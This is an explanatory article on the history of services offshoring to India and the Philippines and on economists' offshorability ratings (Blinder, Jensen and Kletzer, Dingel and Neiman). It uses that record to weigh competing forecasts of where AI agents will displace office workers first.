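# Using the History of Services Offshoring to Forecast Where AI Replaces Workers First

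## Services offshoring and why it is used to forecast AI's effects

Services offshoring is the movement of office and computer work to another country, usually from a high-wage country to a low-wage one. Typical examples are programming, telephone support, bookkeeping and claims processing. Companies in the United States and Europe began doing it on a large scale in the 1990s, and economists soon tried to predict which jobs would move next. AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) can now do much of the same work, so forecasters have gone back to the history of offshoring for evidence about which workers AI will displace first.

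People often treat "offshoring" and "outsourcing" as synonyms. Offshoring concerns the place where the work happens; outsourcing concerns which company does it. Broecke (2024), in *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs*, a paper for the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, crosses the two distinctions in a grid much like this one:

| | Work stays in the home country | Work goes abroad |
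|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | Ordinary in-house work | Captive centre (offshoring only) |
| Outside supplier | Domestic outsourcing | Offshoring and outsourcing together |

Outsourcing is hiring another company to do work, and offshoring is moving work to another country, so a company can do either without the other. An American bank outsources when it hires an American payroll firm, and offshores when it opens its own accounts office in Bangalore. Such an office is a captive centre, though companies now tend to say "global capability centre". Business process outsourcing (BPO) is the business of doing call-centre, data-entry, claims and accounting work for other companies under contract.

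### A claims desk goes to Manila

Suppose a US health insurer employs a few hundred people to process claims. When a form arrives, a clerk types its contents into a standard record, someone checks that the policy covers the treatment, someone else sets the payment, and a supervisor reviews anything unusual. To move this work offshore, the insurer writes down each step, scans the forms, and hires a supplier in Manila whose staff work from the images. The supplier sends the finished records back over the network, and a small US team checks a sample of them.

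Companies offshore services to profit from the difference between wages for similar work in two countries, which is called wage arbitrage. Dossani and Kenney (2003), in *Went for Cost, Stayed for Quality?*, interviewed 46 firms in India. They report that a beginning claims adjuster at the insurer State Farm earned $1,500 a month in 2000, while the same person in India would have earned no more than $300. The wage gap was 80%, but the outsourcers assumed only that a client must save at least 40%. Telephone lines, the supplier's margin and coordination cost (the extra cost of specifying, supervising and correcting work done far away) can use up much of the difference.

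Real claims desks have had similar histories. In November 2020 the Department of Labor's *Certification Regarding Eligibility To Apply for Worker Adjustment Assistance* (2020) made claims-processing staff at the insurer EmblemHealth in Melville, New York, eligible for federal aid for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The Philippines takes in this kind of work, and about 200,000 Filipinos now work in healthcare services such as medical billing, coding and claims, according to *Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the trade association for the Philippine outsourcing industry.

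### How India and the Philippines built the industry

Before moving back offices abroad, American firms moved them from expensive cities to small Midwestern towns, where they eventually ran out of people to hire. Dossani and Kenney thought these domestic moves saved perhaps 20 to 30%. Some credit-card processing went to the Caribbean and Latin America in the 1980s, and India was already selling programming by then.

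American Express opened the first foreign back office in India in 1993. Raman Roy, who led the project, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that when he asked the telecom firm VSNL for lines that never failed, its staff looked at his team "as though we were from some other world". General Electric then hired Roy and opened its own captive centre near Delhi in October 1996. Kennedy (2003) recounts in *IT-Enabled Services (C)* that GE did so after an internal study found up to $10 billion of overhead costs that it could in principle outsource.

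The telephone problem eased quickly. India opened its telecom monopoly to private competitors from 1999, and the dot-com boom left a glut of undersea fibre, so by 2003 a toll-free call answered in India cost little more than one answered in the US. Scanners that could read 200 pages a minute removed the need to ship paper. Companies were also replacing their home-made systems with standard packages from firms such as SAP and Oracle, so a clerk in Mumbai could learn skills that any client would want. The power supply lagged behind, and some Indian outsourcers ran on their own generators and used the public grid only as a last resort.

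Pay was also much lower in India. An American accountant earned about $75,000 a year, while an Indian accountant with American credentials earned about $15,000 and a new call-centre worker in an Indian city earned $2,400. India had enough workers to staff large call centres, which had a median of 1,000 employees, compared with an average of under 400 in the US.

The Philippines started a little later and relied more on telephone work. The Manila newspaper Inquirer's *Timeline* begins with a law on special economic zones in the mid-1990s, followed by the first multinational call centre, which the American company Sykes opened in 1997, and the entry of larger American companies in the early 2000s. Oxford Business Group's *From strength to strength* reports that Philippine colleges were producing about 500,000 English-speaking graduates a year by the mid-2010s. North American clients still buy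 65 to 70% of what the industry sells.

Both industries are now very large. Nasscom, the Indian industry association, puts revenue in the fiscal year to March 2026 at $315 billion, of which $246 billion is exports and $59 billion is BPO-type work (*India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling*, 2026). It puts the workforce at about 5.95 million (Deccan Chronicle, *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*). Those totals include hardware, software products and domestic sales. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, counts only services and gives a figure of about $265 billion, or nearly 7% of GDP (*Technology Services Reimagination Ahead*, 2026).

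The Philippine industry employed 1.89 million people in 2025 and earned $40.3 billion. That is a fraction of India's size but a bigger weight in its own economy. AMRO, a regional body that monitors East Asian economies, puts the 2024 revenue at 8.2% of GDP and the workforce at 3.8% of all employment. (Revenue overstates the contribution to GDP somewhat, since firms buy equipment and services out of it.)

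India and the Philippines sell different services. About 1.68 million of the Philippine jobs are in contact centres and business processes, and each brings in about $20,000 a year, compared with $33,000 for a job in Philippine IT services. India's offshoring industry earns most of its money from software and engineering. An AI tool that answers phones well but programs badly would hurt the Philippine industry and spare India's, and a tool with the opposite strengths could do the reverse.

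### Why forecasters compare AI with offshoring

Work went abroad when the client could specify it in writing, send it electronically, and easily check it when it came back. Much the same conditions make work suitable for an AI agent, which follows written instructions, receives its inputs and returns its results as data, and makes mistakes that someone has to catch. A task's review share is the human time still needed to check and finish the AI's work, as a fraction of the time the task took before. Tasks that a client could check from 8,000 miles away probably have a low review share.

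Economists noticed the overlap between offshoring and automation long before language models. *Offshoring and the migration of jobs*, a research survey from IZA World of Labor, attributes it to codification. Once a firm can write a routine task down as precise instructions, either a machine or a worker abroad can follow them. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder put more emphasis on electronic delivery. In *Fear of Offshoring*, Blinder (2005) argued that the threatened jobs would be those whose services can be delivered electronically with little loss of quality, and that this had little to do with schooling. Typing and security analysis were already being done from India, while Blinder considered taxi drivers and airline pilots safe. This led to the idea of offshorability, meaning how easily someone in another country could do a job, whether or not the work ever moves. Blinder and others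 went on to rate occupations by it. AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, is a similar measure, since it also captures potential rather than job loss.

The best argument for the comparison is that language models are good at the kind of mildly irregular work that firms sent abroad. In 2003 Dossani and Kenney remarked that firms under pressure to cut costs had tried automation, but that many "routine" activities were not routine enough for software, so people still had to step in. Those activities went to India. They first had to be broken into parts, and Dossani and Kenney (2006), in *The Next Wave of Globalization*, describe how the 1990s management fashion for "reengineering" split office processes into standard steps with clean handover points. The outsourcing hubs therefore ended up with work that was too irregular for the software of the time but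 regular enough to send abroad. A 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that some researchers expect AI systems to work as "drop-in remote workers", which is roughly what the Manila claims desk already is to the insurer.

Recent evidence on programming fits the pattern. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied large companies that bought GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found that hiring fell mainly for junior programmers. They attribute this to junior jobs consisting of separate tasks that a manager can easily specify, delegate and evaluate, while senior jobs tie coding to design and judgment.

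Work that suits offshoring only loosely matches work that suits AI. Dossani and Kenney found that difficult technical support for corporate clients sometimes moved to India more easily than simple calls from retail customers, because Indian engineers knew the technology well but were less comfortable with American small talk. AI systems don't have that weakness, though they have others. Offshorability ratings that mark a job down for accent or cultural distance therefore count a barrier that matters much less for AI.

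### Where the comparison breaks down

Offshoring moves a job to another person. The IZA survey gives the example of a British bank that shifts 500 back-office posts to India. Britain loses 500 jobs and India gains them, and the bank may use its savings to grow and hire again at home. If the bank gives the work to AI instead, it may still grow and hire, but India doesn't gain the 500 jobs. A Filipino clerk's wage is also spent mostly in the Philippines, whereas a payment for an AI agent goes to whoever supplies the agent. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) uses Brazilian figures to model an economy that buys its AI agents from abroad. In the model, firms adopt the agents whenever they are cheaper than local labour. But if suppliers have enough bargaining power to keep more than about 15% of the gain, a further switch to foreign agents in local services lowers Brazil's own output, however cheap the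 agents are to run.

AI also has no wage, time zone or limited supply of recruits, all of which slowed or shaped offshoring. Indian call centres were losing about 3.5% of their staff every month in 2003, and Broecke notes that rising pay in offshore countries has narrowed the cost gap in recent years. An AI agent costs roughly the same whether it replaces a clerk in New York or one in Manila, and the forecasts below rely heavily on this.

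Finally, a supplier can release AI in every country at once. Offshoring happened one client at a time, and moving work to India took about a month for a simple outbound call centre and up to a year for a complicated back office. This difference should not be overstated, because companies everywhere are slow to buy a tool and reorganise around it. Copilot had reached 62% of the companies in Raymond and Dillon's sample two and a half years after its launch, and all of them were already customers of the firm selling it.

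Offshoring always moved jobs from high-wage workers to low-wage workers, but AI can displace both. The history of offshoring therefore doesn't directly show whether AI will replace workers in high-wage or low-wage regions first.

### Three forecasts

According to the offshore-first forecast, AI will displace workers in outsourcing hubs before similar workers in rich countries. Outsourced work is already written down, digitised and separate from the rest of the client's business, so a client can hand it to an AI agent with little preparation. It is also easier to cut, because a client can let an outside supplier's contract lapse and, as Raymond and Dillon point out, firms face less social pressure over jobs outside their home country. Many people have expected this outcome for the Philippines, but employment there is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this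 industry* (2026).

The high-wage-first forecast is that AI will replace onshore workers, those in the client's own country, first because replacing them saves the most. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025), an economic modelling paper, treats this direct saving as the most intuitive consideration for a manager deciding where to put an AI agent. Nasscom's 2003 estimates put the cost of an hour of call-centre or back-office work at $27.80 in the US and $5.20 in India. If an AI agent did that hour's work for $4, including the cost of checking it, replacing the American worker would save $23.80 and replacing the Indian worker would save $1.20. At $6, only replacing the American worker would save money.

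*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people set up AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, found more delegation in better-paid occupations. This is partly because current tools happen to reach better-paid work, and the pattern disappears in occupations that require a master's degree.

Under the more-offshoring forecast, AI makes offshore workers more useful, so companies send them more work. Language models can reduce language barriers, explain an unfamiliar codebase, and supply some of the background that colleagues at headquarters learn informally. If AI removes those disadvantages while the wage gap remains, offshore workers become a better bargain. There is some precedent for this. Broecke cites research by Katherine Stapleton finding that the use of machine learning, an earlier form of AI, led firms to offshore more services, particularly to developing countries such as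 India.

The dispute between the offshore-first and high-wage-first forecasts depends largely on what work is left onshore. An insurer that sent its claims desk to Manila fifteen years ago has no American claims clerks to replace, however much that would save. If the remaining work stayed because nobody could specify or check it, it will be hard for an AI agent too, however high the wage. If it stayed out of habit, or because of privacy rules or customers' dislike of foreign accents, it is exposed to AI, and high wages make the potential saving large.

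### Which occupation, which region, how fast

All three forecasts are about regions. They can name the same occupations, and mostly do, since claims processing, customer support and routine programming come near the top of anyone's list. A rating of occupations therefore cannot decide between them, and it doesn't give a date either. Blinder's distinction between work that can be delivered electronically and work that can't was a claim about what could eventually move. When he made it, the fragmentary studies available suggested that fewer than a million American service jobs had moved offshore, less than the US normally loses in two weeks.

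The apparent speed of offshoring also depends on which country one looks at. In the year to March 2003, employment in India's offshore business processes rose by more than 60%, from 106,000 to 171,500. This growth was a boom in Bangalore but hardly visible in American statistics. Job losses from AI could be similarly uneven, because a loss too small to register in the US labour market would be a major one for the Philippines.

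Forecasts of how fast AI will affect jobs vary widely. The Carnegie Endowment paper attributes this to the number of things forecasters have to guess at once: how fast AI improves, how quickly firms adopt it, how well it substitutes for people, how firms and workers adapt, and what it costs.

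## Ratings of which jobs could be done from abroad

In the mid-2000s nobody knew how many American service jobs had gone abroad, because official statistics did not track it. Economists instead estimated how many jobs could go, which they could do without such data. Their estimates ran from 11% to 38% of jobs, a range that Blinder, in a column for the economics site VoxEU, called "distressingly wide". The estimates differ partly because they cover different time horizons. Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll of Berkeley arrived at 11% by counting only occupations where some offshoring had already happened or was planned. The higher estimates are meant to include all jobs that could move in principle, and their methods differ greatly from one another.

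### Inferring it from geography

The economists Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer looked for services that Americans already sell to one another over long distances. *"Fear" and Offshoring* (2008) gives the example of Seattle, whose share of US software-publishing jobs is about 18 times its share of the population. People in Seattle don't use 18 times as much software as other Americans, so the city must be selling it elsewhere. If a firm in Seattle can supply a customer in Ohio, a firm in Bangalore might be able to as well.

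Jensen and Kletzer (2010), in *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs*, turn this into a number. From the 2000 census they take each metropolitan area's share of an occupation's workers and compare it with the area's share of demand for the work. They sort the areas by employment share, keep a running total of jobs (Y) and of demand (D), and compute a Gini coefficient, the statistic better known as a measure of income inequality:

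G = | 1 − Σ (Yᵢ₋₁ + Yᵢ)(Dᵢ − Dᵢ₋₁) |

In a country of two cities with equal demand for bookkeeping, G is 0 if each city has half the bookkeepers and 0.5 if one city has all of them. Jensen and Kletzer treat an occupation as tradable once G reaches 0.1, which in this example means a 60–40 split. They chose that threshold because it sorts physical goods sensibly. Only five of 92 industries in farming, mining and manufacturing fall below it, including cement.

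Blinder reports that Jensen and Kletzer found 38% of US workers in tradable occupations. Their later publications put about 40% of employment in tradable industries and 28% in tradable occupations, so the 38% is probably the share in tradable industries.

Judging tradability by where jobs are located misclassifies some occupations. It rates 96% of legal employment as tradable but only 7% of office and administrative support, which includes data-entry and billing clerks. Clerks work everywhere because most firms have kept their own. Their location reflects how firms organise work now, but offshoring happens when firms reorganise it. The method also rates casino dealers as tradable because they cluster in a few cities, though they can't do their jobs from abroad. Jensen and Kletzer acknowledge these problems. *The tradability of services* (Gervais and Jensen, 2019) develops the approach further,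 using the location of output and demand to estimate trade costs for 969 industries.

### Blinder's questions

Blinder thought the odd results came from leaving out human judgment. For *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (2009), he and a research assistant read through the entries in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation, and scored 817 occupations by hand. (He split a few of the roughly 800 official codes.) They first asked whether the worker has to be at a particular place in the United States. If not, they asked whether the worker has to be near the rest of the work unit, and if so, whether the whole unit has to be in the US.

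| Category | How a job gets there | Score | Examples | US jobs, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | Worker can be anywhere | 76–100 | Programmers, data-entry keyers, reservation agents | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | Worker must be with the unit, but the unit can move | 51–75 | Most factory jobs, credit analysts | 20.7 million |
| Hard to offshore | Worker must be with the unit, and the unit must be in the US | 26–50 | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million |
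| Non-offshorable | Worker must be at a particular US place | 0–25 | Nurses, taxi drivers, child care workers | 92.6 million |

A customer service agent who answers calls about credit-card bills doesn't have to work at any particular American address or near colleagues, so the job goes into the top category, with a score of 94. A child care worker has to be where the children are, so the first question is enough to give that job a score of 0.

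Real occupations do not always fit into one category. "Customer service representative" also covers people who travel to meet clients, so Blinder divided the occupation into four equal parts and put one in each category. Three parts received scores of 94, 70 and 38, and the part that cannot move abroad received none. He and a co-author later conceded that splits like this involved a lot of guesswork.

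Within a category, Blinder based the exact score mostly on how much personal contact the job needs. O*NET rates the importance of 41 work activities to each occupation on a scale from 0 to 100. Financial analysts and sales managers both get 84 for maintaining personal relationships. But the analysts get 28 for working directly with the public and 62 for selling or influencing people, while the sales managers get 74 and 78. Blinder gave the analysts an offshorability score of 76 and the sales managers a 26.

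He then tried three cutoffs. Counting scores of 51 and above makes 22.2% of American jobs, or 28.9 million, offshorable. Lowering the cutoff to 37 gives 25.6%, and lowering it to 26 gives 29.0%, or 37.8 million. His best guess was 26 to 29%. These figures are less precise than they look, because about two-fifths of the jobs added by lowering the cutoff from 51 to 37 are parts of four office occupations, including customer service. He had split those occupations by assumption and scored these parts at 38.

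### Formulas built on O*NET

Hand scoring is hard for anyone else to repeat, and Blinder worried that he might unconsciously bend the scores to fit his beliefs. So he also tried a formula. He picked five O*NET activities that suggest a job needs personal contact, such as caring for others and selling, and combined the importance (I) and the required level (L) of each:

S = Σ I^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

A high S means a job is hard to move. For a child care worker, caring for others has an importance of 84 and a level of 65, which adds about 77 points to S. For a data-entry keyer, the values are 4 and 9, which add about 5. Those results seem reasonable, but the formula ranks telemarketers 208th of 259 occupations for offshorability, while Blinder ranked them near the top. Telemarketers score as hard to move because they spend all day selling, and the formula can't reflect that they sell by phone. The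 rank correlation between the formula's scores and Blinder's own was only 0.16.

Other economists have accepted such errors to get a rule that anyone can apply. Sergio Firpo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux (2011) used the same two-thirds and one-third weights to score occupations on face-to-face contact, on-site work and decision-making, and treated high scores as protection from offshoring. David Autor and David Dorn (2013) averaged the face-to-face and on-site scores and reversed the sign. Both indices are popular because researchers can add them to any dataset that records occupations, but both have the telemarketer problem.

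Jensen and Kletzer also built an index from O*NET. It uses eleven activities, scoring a job higher for handling information and using computers and lower for personal contact, on-site inspection, creative thinking and decision-making. Of 457 service occupations, it ranks mathematical technicians as the most offshorable and barbers as the least.

During the pandemic, *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) produced a related measure. It used O*NET survey answers to rule out any occupation whose workers must, for example, be outdoors every day or operate vehicles. The remaining occupations made up 37% of American jobs and 46% of all wages. These shares are well above Blinder's, even though he counted factory jobs and Dingel and Neiman did not. The difference lies mostly in desk and classroom work. Blinder classed college teaching as non-offshorable because he thought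 its quality would suffer badly if done remotely, whereas Dingel and Neiman asked only whether people could do the job from home. Being able to work from home is also a weaker condition than being replaceable by someone in another country, with a different time zone, accent and legal system.

### Asking the workers

Jobs with the same occupation code can differ a lot, as customer service shows, so Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, rated individual jobs. In the summer of 2008, a survey firm phoned a random sample of 2,513 American workers, who each described their job and answered questions about it. Only 18% of the people the firm tried to reach took part. Blinder and Krueger got three ratings from each interview.

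For the simplest rating, the interviewer told workers that a telephone survey-taker could call from a foreign country but a barber has to be with the customer, then asked which kind of job they had. By this measure, 25.3% of jobs were offshorable. Some workers misunderstood the question, including a man who said he had to be physically present because his work arrived through queues on a mainframe at the office.

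The next rating came from a series of questions about how much face-to-face contact the job involved, how much of the work the person could do remotely, and how much quality would fall as a result. By this rating, 27.5% of jobs could be done from abroad. For the last rating, professional coders who never spoke to the worker read the job description and scored it on a five-point scale. This put the share at about 20%, or 22 to 23% with some allowance for better technology.

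### How far the measures agree

| Measure | Basis | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and Kletzer, geography | Where an occupation's workers are | 28% |
| Jensen and Kletzer, task index | Eleven O*NET activities | 27% of service jobs in the top class |
| Blinder | Judgment, by occupation | 22.2%, 25.6% or 29.0% |
| Blinder and Krueger, coders | Judgment, by job | 20–23% |
| Blinder and Krueger, workers | Workers' own answers | 25.3% or 27.5% |
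| Dingel and Neiman | Whether people can do the job at home | 37% |

The totals are fairly close, and Blinder and Krueger call it a robust finding that about a quarter of American jobs are offshorable. But the ratings often disagree about which jobs those are. The coders and the workers' own classifications agreed on 70% of jobs. Because both rated most jobs as not offshorable, they would have agreed on about 64% by chance. Roughly 38% of jobs were offshorable according to at least one of the two, and only 8% according to both. Blinder and Krueger split the "mixed" answers at random, which exaggerates the disagreement a little. Much of the disagreement is over factory work. The coders rated 81% of production jobs as offshorable, while workers in those jobs put the share at 14 to 28%, presumably because they considered whether they could run their machines from home.

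Jensen and Kletzer's two indices, one based on geography and the other on tasks, often disagree. When they sorted occupations into three classes by each index, the classes matched for 41% of occupations, compared with about a third expected by chance. For example, office support is 7% tradable by the geographic index, but 64% of its employment is in the top class of the task index.

Raters who apply the same definition agree more closely. Blinder hired a human resources professional to score the occupations independently, and the two agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all for 587 of 799 occupations, or 73%. Among the jobs that both considered offshorable, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.38. Blinder reports a kappa coefficient, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.79, but applying his formula to his table gives about 0.44.

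The largest check of Alan Blinder's ratings came from Harvard Business School, where 901 MBA students, in 152 teams, each rated 20 occupations. *A Replication Study of Alan Blinder's "How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?"* (2008) reports a correlation of 0.60 with Blinder's scores and estimates that between 21% and 42% of U.S. jobs could be offshored. The students' scores and Blinder's had nearly the same distribution above about 46. Below that, in the less clear-cut cases, the students were much more willing to believe that a job could move abroad.

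The ratings are more reliable for the most and least offshorable jobs than for those in between. Raters consistently put data entry near the top and nursing near the bottom, but the ratings for paralegals and purchasing managers depend on who did the scoring, and so does any forecast that relies on them.

### Skill and pay

Blinder found almost no relation between offshorability and skill, although many people expected offshoring to threaten mainly low-skilled work. The rank correlation was 0.08 with education and 0.01 with wages. He calculated these only over the 291 occupations he listed scores for, which leaves out the hundreds of jobs he thought could never move, from waiters to surgeons.

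Studies with wider coverage find that offshorable jobs are somewhat better in education or pay. Across Jensen and Kletzer's service occupations, the rank correlation between offshorability and the share of college graduates is 0.31. In Blinder and Krueger's survey, the coders rated 15% of jobs paying under $25,000 as offshorable and 25% of those paying $75,000 to $100,000. The Harvard students' ratings also rose with pay, or rose and then fell. Blinder had found that people in the most offshorable jobs earned about 14% less than their education would predict, one sign of pressure on wages, but neither the students' ratings nor the survey reproduced this result.

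Blinder gives data-entry keyers an offshorability score of 100 and actuaries 96. By Jensen and Kletzer's figures, the median keyer earned $23,810 in 2005 and the median actuary $81,640. A firm could learn almost nothing from the scores about which of the two to replace first, which matters for the forecast that high-wage workers will be replaced first.

### Is offshorable work also routine?

If codified work suits both foreign workers and machines, offshorable jobs should mostly be routine ones. Blinder and Krueger tested this by asking workers how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. About half of the workers said they spent more than half their day on such tasks.

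Routine jobs were no more offshorable than other jobs on any of the three measures. By the workers' own classification, 18% of routine jobs were offshorable, compared with 32% of other jobs. The chain of questions put the figures at 21% and 34%, and the coders' ratings showed essentially no difference.

Some of this probably comes from the wording. Cooks and cleaners do short, repetitive tasks all day, but they have to do them on site. But when Blinder and Krueger compare workers within the same broad occupations and industries, those in routine jobs still rate their own jobs as less offshorable, and the coders' ratings still show no significant difference. Jensen and Kletzer, who believed that routine belonged in the definition, also found that it made little difference. When they dropped creative thinking and decision-making from their index, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with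 the old one.

Whether a job could be moved abroad was a poor guide to whether the software of 2008 could automate it. Blinder's example was a scientist at a drug company, whose work could be done in India but not by a computer. Many of the jobs he ranked as most offshorable are similar, including those of editors, economists and statisticians. AI agents can handle some work that was too irregular for that software, so the two categories now overlap more, but still only partly.

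A low score is a good sign that a job is also hard for AI to replace when, as in child care and plumbing, the score is low because someone has to be there. An AI agent that works through a computer can't be there either. Jobs that score low because of law, custom or quality are less secure from AI. Blinder put lawyers at 51 or below, for example, but much legal work consists of reading and drafting, which can be done through a computer.

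A high score is weaker evidence. By the coders' ratings, more than a quarter of all offshorable jobs are in production work, such as welding, which a language model cannot do. The rest are desk jobs whose inputs and outputs are data, and an AI agent can at least attempt that work. Whether it can replace the worker depends largely on the review share, which no offshorability rating measures. Proofreaders and actuaries score 95 and 96, but a client can check a proofread page in a minute or two, while checking an actuary's estimate of an insurer's future claims may take another actuary. A client who offshores the work can rely on the judgment of a qualified person abroad, but a client who uses an AI agent still has to find somebody to take responsibility for the result.

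Offshorability therefore works best as a filter that removes most of the jobs AI agents cannot do. It gives little indication of the order in which agents will take over the others. AI exposure scores, many of which are also based on O*NET task lists, are meant to estimate that order directly.

### What a rating leaves out

Blinder meant his scores as rankings, not as probabilities that a job will move. A job that scores 100 is not 5% more offshorable than one that scores 95. The scores also don't include prices. A job can score 94 and still stay because coordination costs cancel out the wage savings, or because the firm is too small to bother moving it.

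The scores also don't measure whether anyone is willing to move the work. Blinder and Krueger note that radiologists could read American scans from abroad, but licensing rules largely prevent it, so hospitals that want cheaper readings send the scans to Indiana rather than overseas. The coders rated 6.5% of jobs that require a licence as offshorable, compared with 24.3% of other jobs. Licensing may also slow AI, since regulators can require a human signature.

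Blinder estimated only that offshoring would take "perhaps a decade or two", assuming that communications technology would keep improving without a breakthrough. Forecasts with dates were much smaller. The consultancy Forrester predicted in the early 2000s that the US would lose about 3.4 million service jobs to offshoring by 2015, around a tenth of the number Blinder considered possible. Blinder himself compared services to manufacturing, which still employed almost 10% of American workers even though nearly all its jobs had been offshorable for decades. Adam Ozimek later tested Blinder's scores against actual employment, and Agostina Brinatti and co-authors built a measure from cross-border contracts, which record work that actually moved.

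Jensen and Kletzer (2008) raise a more basic objection. Tradable services can be exported as well as imported, and the United States exports more services than it imports. They expected only about a third of tradable service jobs, mostly the less skilled ones, to face serious competition from low-wage countries, and thought that engineers and software developers would gain customers abroad. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, the tendency of each country to specialise in what it does relatively well. This is a good reason to doubt that low Indian wages would eliminate American engineering jobs, but it is much less reassuring about AI, because an American engineer's advantage over engineers elsewhere is no protection against a system that clients in both countries can buy.

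All these ratings cover jobs that were still in the United States when the data were collected. Insurance claims clerks, for example, score 93 on Blinder's scale, and the United States had 239,120 of them in 2004. The data leave out clerks in Manila who were already doing the same work, although the offshore-first forecast is mainly about them.

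## What happened to jobs and wages after those ratings

Blinder published the first version of his scores in 2007. Ten years later, economists could compare the scores with what American employers had done.

### Ozimek's test of Blinder's scores

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, made the most direct comparison. He matched Blinder's scores to job counts for 414 occupations from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Over the decade, the most offshorable occupations grew about as fast as the least offshorable, and the relation between score and growth was statistically insignificant in every version he tried. These versions included weighting occupations by size, counting them equally, leaving out those that Blinder thought could never move (which Ozimek had entered at a score of 25), and dropping some occupations for which he had averaged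 several of Blinder's scores.

The scores did predict working from home. The share of employed Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017. Occupations with high scores had larger shares of people working at home in 2017 and larger increases over the decade, and the relation was highly significant. Ozimek concludes that Blinder was right about which jobs people could do remotely, but that firms mostly gave the remote work to Americans rather than to workers abroad.

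Ozimek worked for Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for remote work, and his finding that remote work is good news for Americans suits its business. Anyone can repeat his main test, because it uses only Census data and Blinder's published scores. His evidence from Upwork's own records needs more caution. He reports that American clients hire more freelancers from the US than from any other country, and treats this as a sign that Americans can compete, but the US could rank first and still get a minority of the work. In *The International Price of Remote Work*, Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2021) collected data from a similar large platform, where American employers gave 79% of their jobs to workers abroad.

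The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had already published a cruder check as an opinion piece. The piece tracked 22 large occupations on Blinder's list from May 2002 to May 2005. Their total employment rose 7.7%, from 14.6 million to 15.7 million, and pay rose in all 22. The number of computer programmers fell by 68,000, or nearly 15%, but four related occupations, including software engineering, gained a total of about 210,000 jobs. Telemarketing lost almost 19,000 jobs, probably more because of the national "do not call" registry than offshoring to India.

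### What the occupation totals hide

An occupation can keep the same number of jobs while much of its work moves abroad. Suppose employers need 3% more software work every year, while their need for other kinds of work stays the same. After ten years they need 34% more software work. If they have sent a quarter of it to India by then, the number of American software jobs is almost unchanged. A regression like Ozimek's would show no harm from offshoring, even though the occupation would have had about a third more jobs without it. Software work did grow quickly in those years, so something like this may have happened, but Ozimek's test can't show whether it did.

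Occupation codes also group together jobs that face very different competition. The 2002–2005 figures show the fall in programming only because programmers and software engineers have separate codes. Junior and senior accountants share a code, so the figures could hide it if a firm sent junior work to Manila while hiring more seniors at home.

Finally, employment in an occupation can stay stable while the people in it change. If a claims clerk in her fifties loses her job and takes a worse one, and a graduate in another state becomes a claims clerk, the occupation hasn't shrunk, but the first clerk is much worse off.

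The forecast of tens of millions of lost jobs was still wrong. If offshoring had removed even a tenth of the jobs Blinder listed, with nothing to offset it, the most exposed occupations would have visibly fallen behind. Many of Blinder's readers made that forecast, but he did not, since he expected only a fraction of offshorable jobs to move. To detect the smaller effects, economists had to start from data on the trade itself.

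### Effects on industries

Amiti and Wei (2009), in *Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses?*, studied US manufacturing from 1992 to 2000. Official statistics don't record how much of its services each industry buys abroad, so they estimated it. For industry i, adding up over five services j:

OSSᵢ = Σⱼ (i's purchases of j ÷ i's total non-energy inputs) × (US imports of j ÷ US use of j)

In 2000, business services such as consulting and data processing made up 12% of the average industry's inputs, and the US imported 2.2% of the business services it used (production plus imports minus exports). Multiplying the two gives an offshored share of just under 0.3% of inputs. For all five services together, the offshored share rose from 0.18% of inputs in 1992 to 0.29% in 2000, while imported materials were already at 17%.

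When Amiti and Wei divided manufacturing into 450 industries, they found a significant loss of jobs, averaging about 3% of employment per industry, but with 96 broader industries they found no significant effect. The industries that offshored most were small, so the loss for manufacturing as a whole was only about 0.4%, or roughly 70,000 of 17 million jobs. They think the losses disappear in the broader grouping because neighbouring industries were growing and American workers move between them fairly easily. In *Service Offshoring and Productivity* (2009), they attribute around 10% of the growth in manufacturing labour productivity in the same years to services offshoring.

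These estimates are limited because they use data that end in 2000, before the Indian boom, and assume that every industry imports the same share of a given service. Feenstra (2009), in *Comment on "Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses?"*, also objects that Amiti and Wei count all workers together. During the 1990s, non-production staff in American factories, who are mostly office workers, became better paid relative to production workers, but their relative numbers fell. Firms could have caused both changes by sending their lowest-paid office jobs abroad, which would leave fewer office workers with higher average pay. Feenstra adds that the growing service sector may instead have been hiring skilled people away from manufacturing.

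The IZA World of Labor survey cites estimates of a similar size for rich countries generally. In one prominent study, a 1% increase in offshoring reduced an industry's employment by 0.15% in manufacturing and 0.08% in services.

### Effects on occupations and workers

Crinò (2007), in *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment*, did the kind of breakdown Feenstra wanted. He estimated how rising service imports changed demand for each of more than 100 American white-collar occupations and compared the results with each occupation's skill level and tradability. High-skilled employment rose, while medium- and low-skilled employment fell. Among occupations with similar skill levels, the tradable ones did worse. The published version, Crinò (2010), states the first result more cautiously, as a gain for skilled occupations relative to less skilled ones.

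This may explain part of Ozimek's null result. Blinder's most offshorable occupations include both data-entry keyers and actuaries. By Crinò's estimates, tradability works against both occupations, while skill level works against the keyers and in favour of the actuaries. A simple comparison of offshorability scores with job growth mixes these effects.

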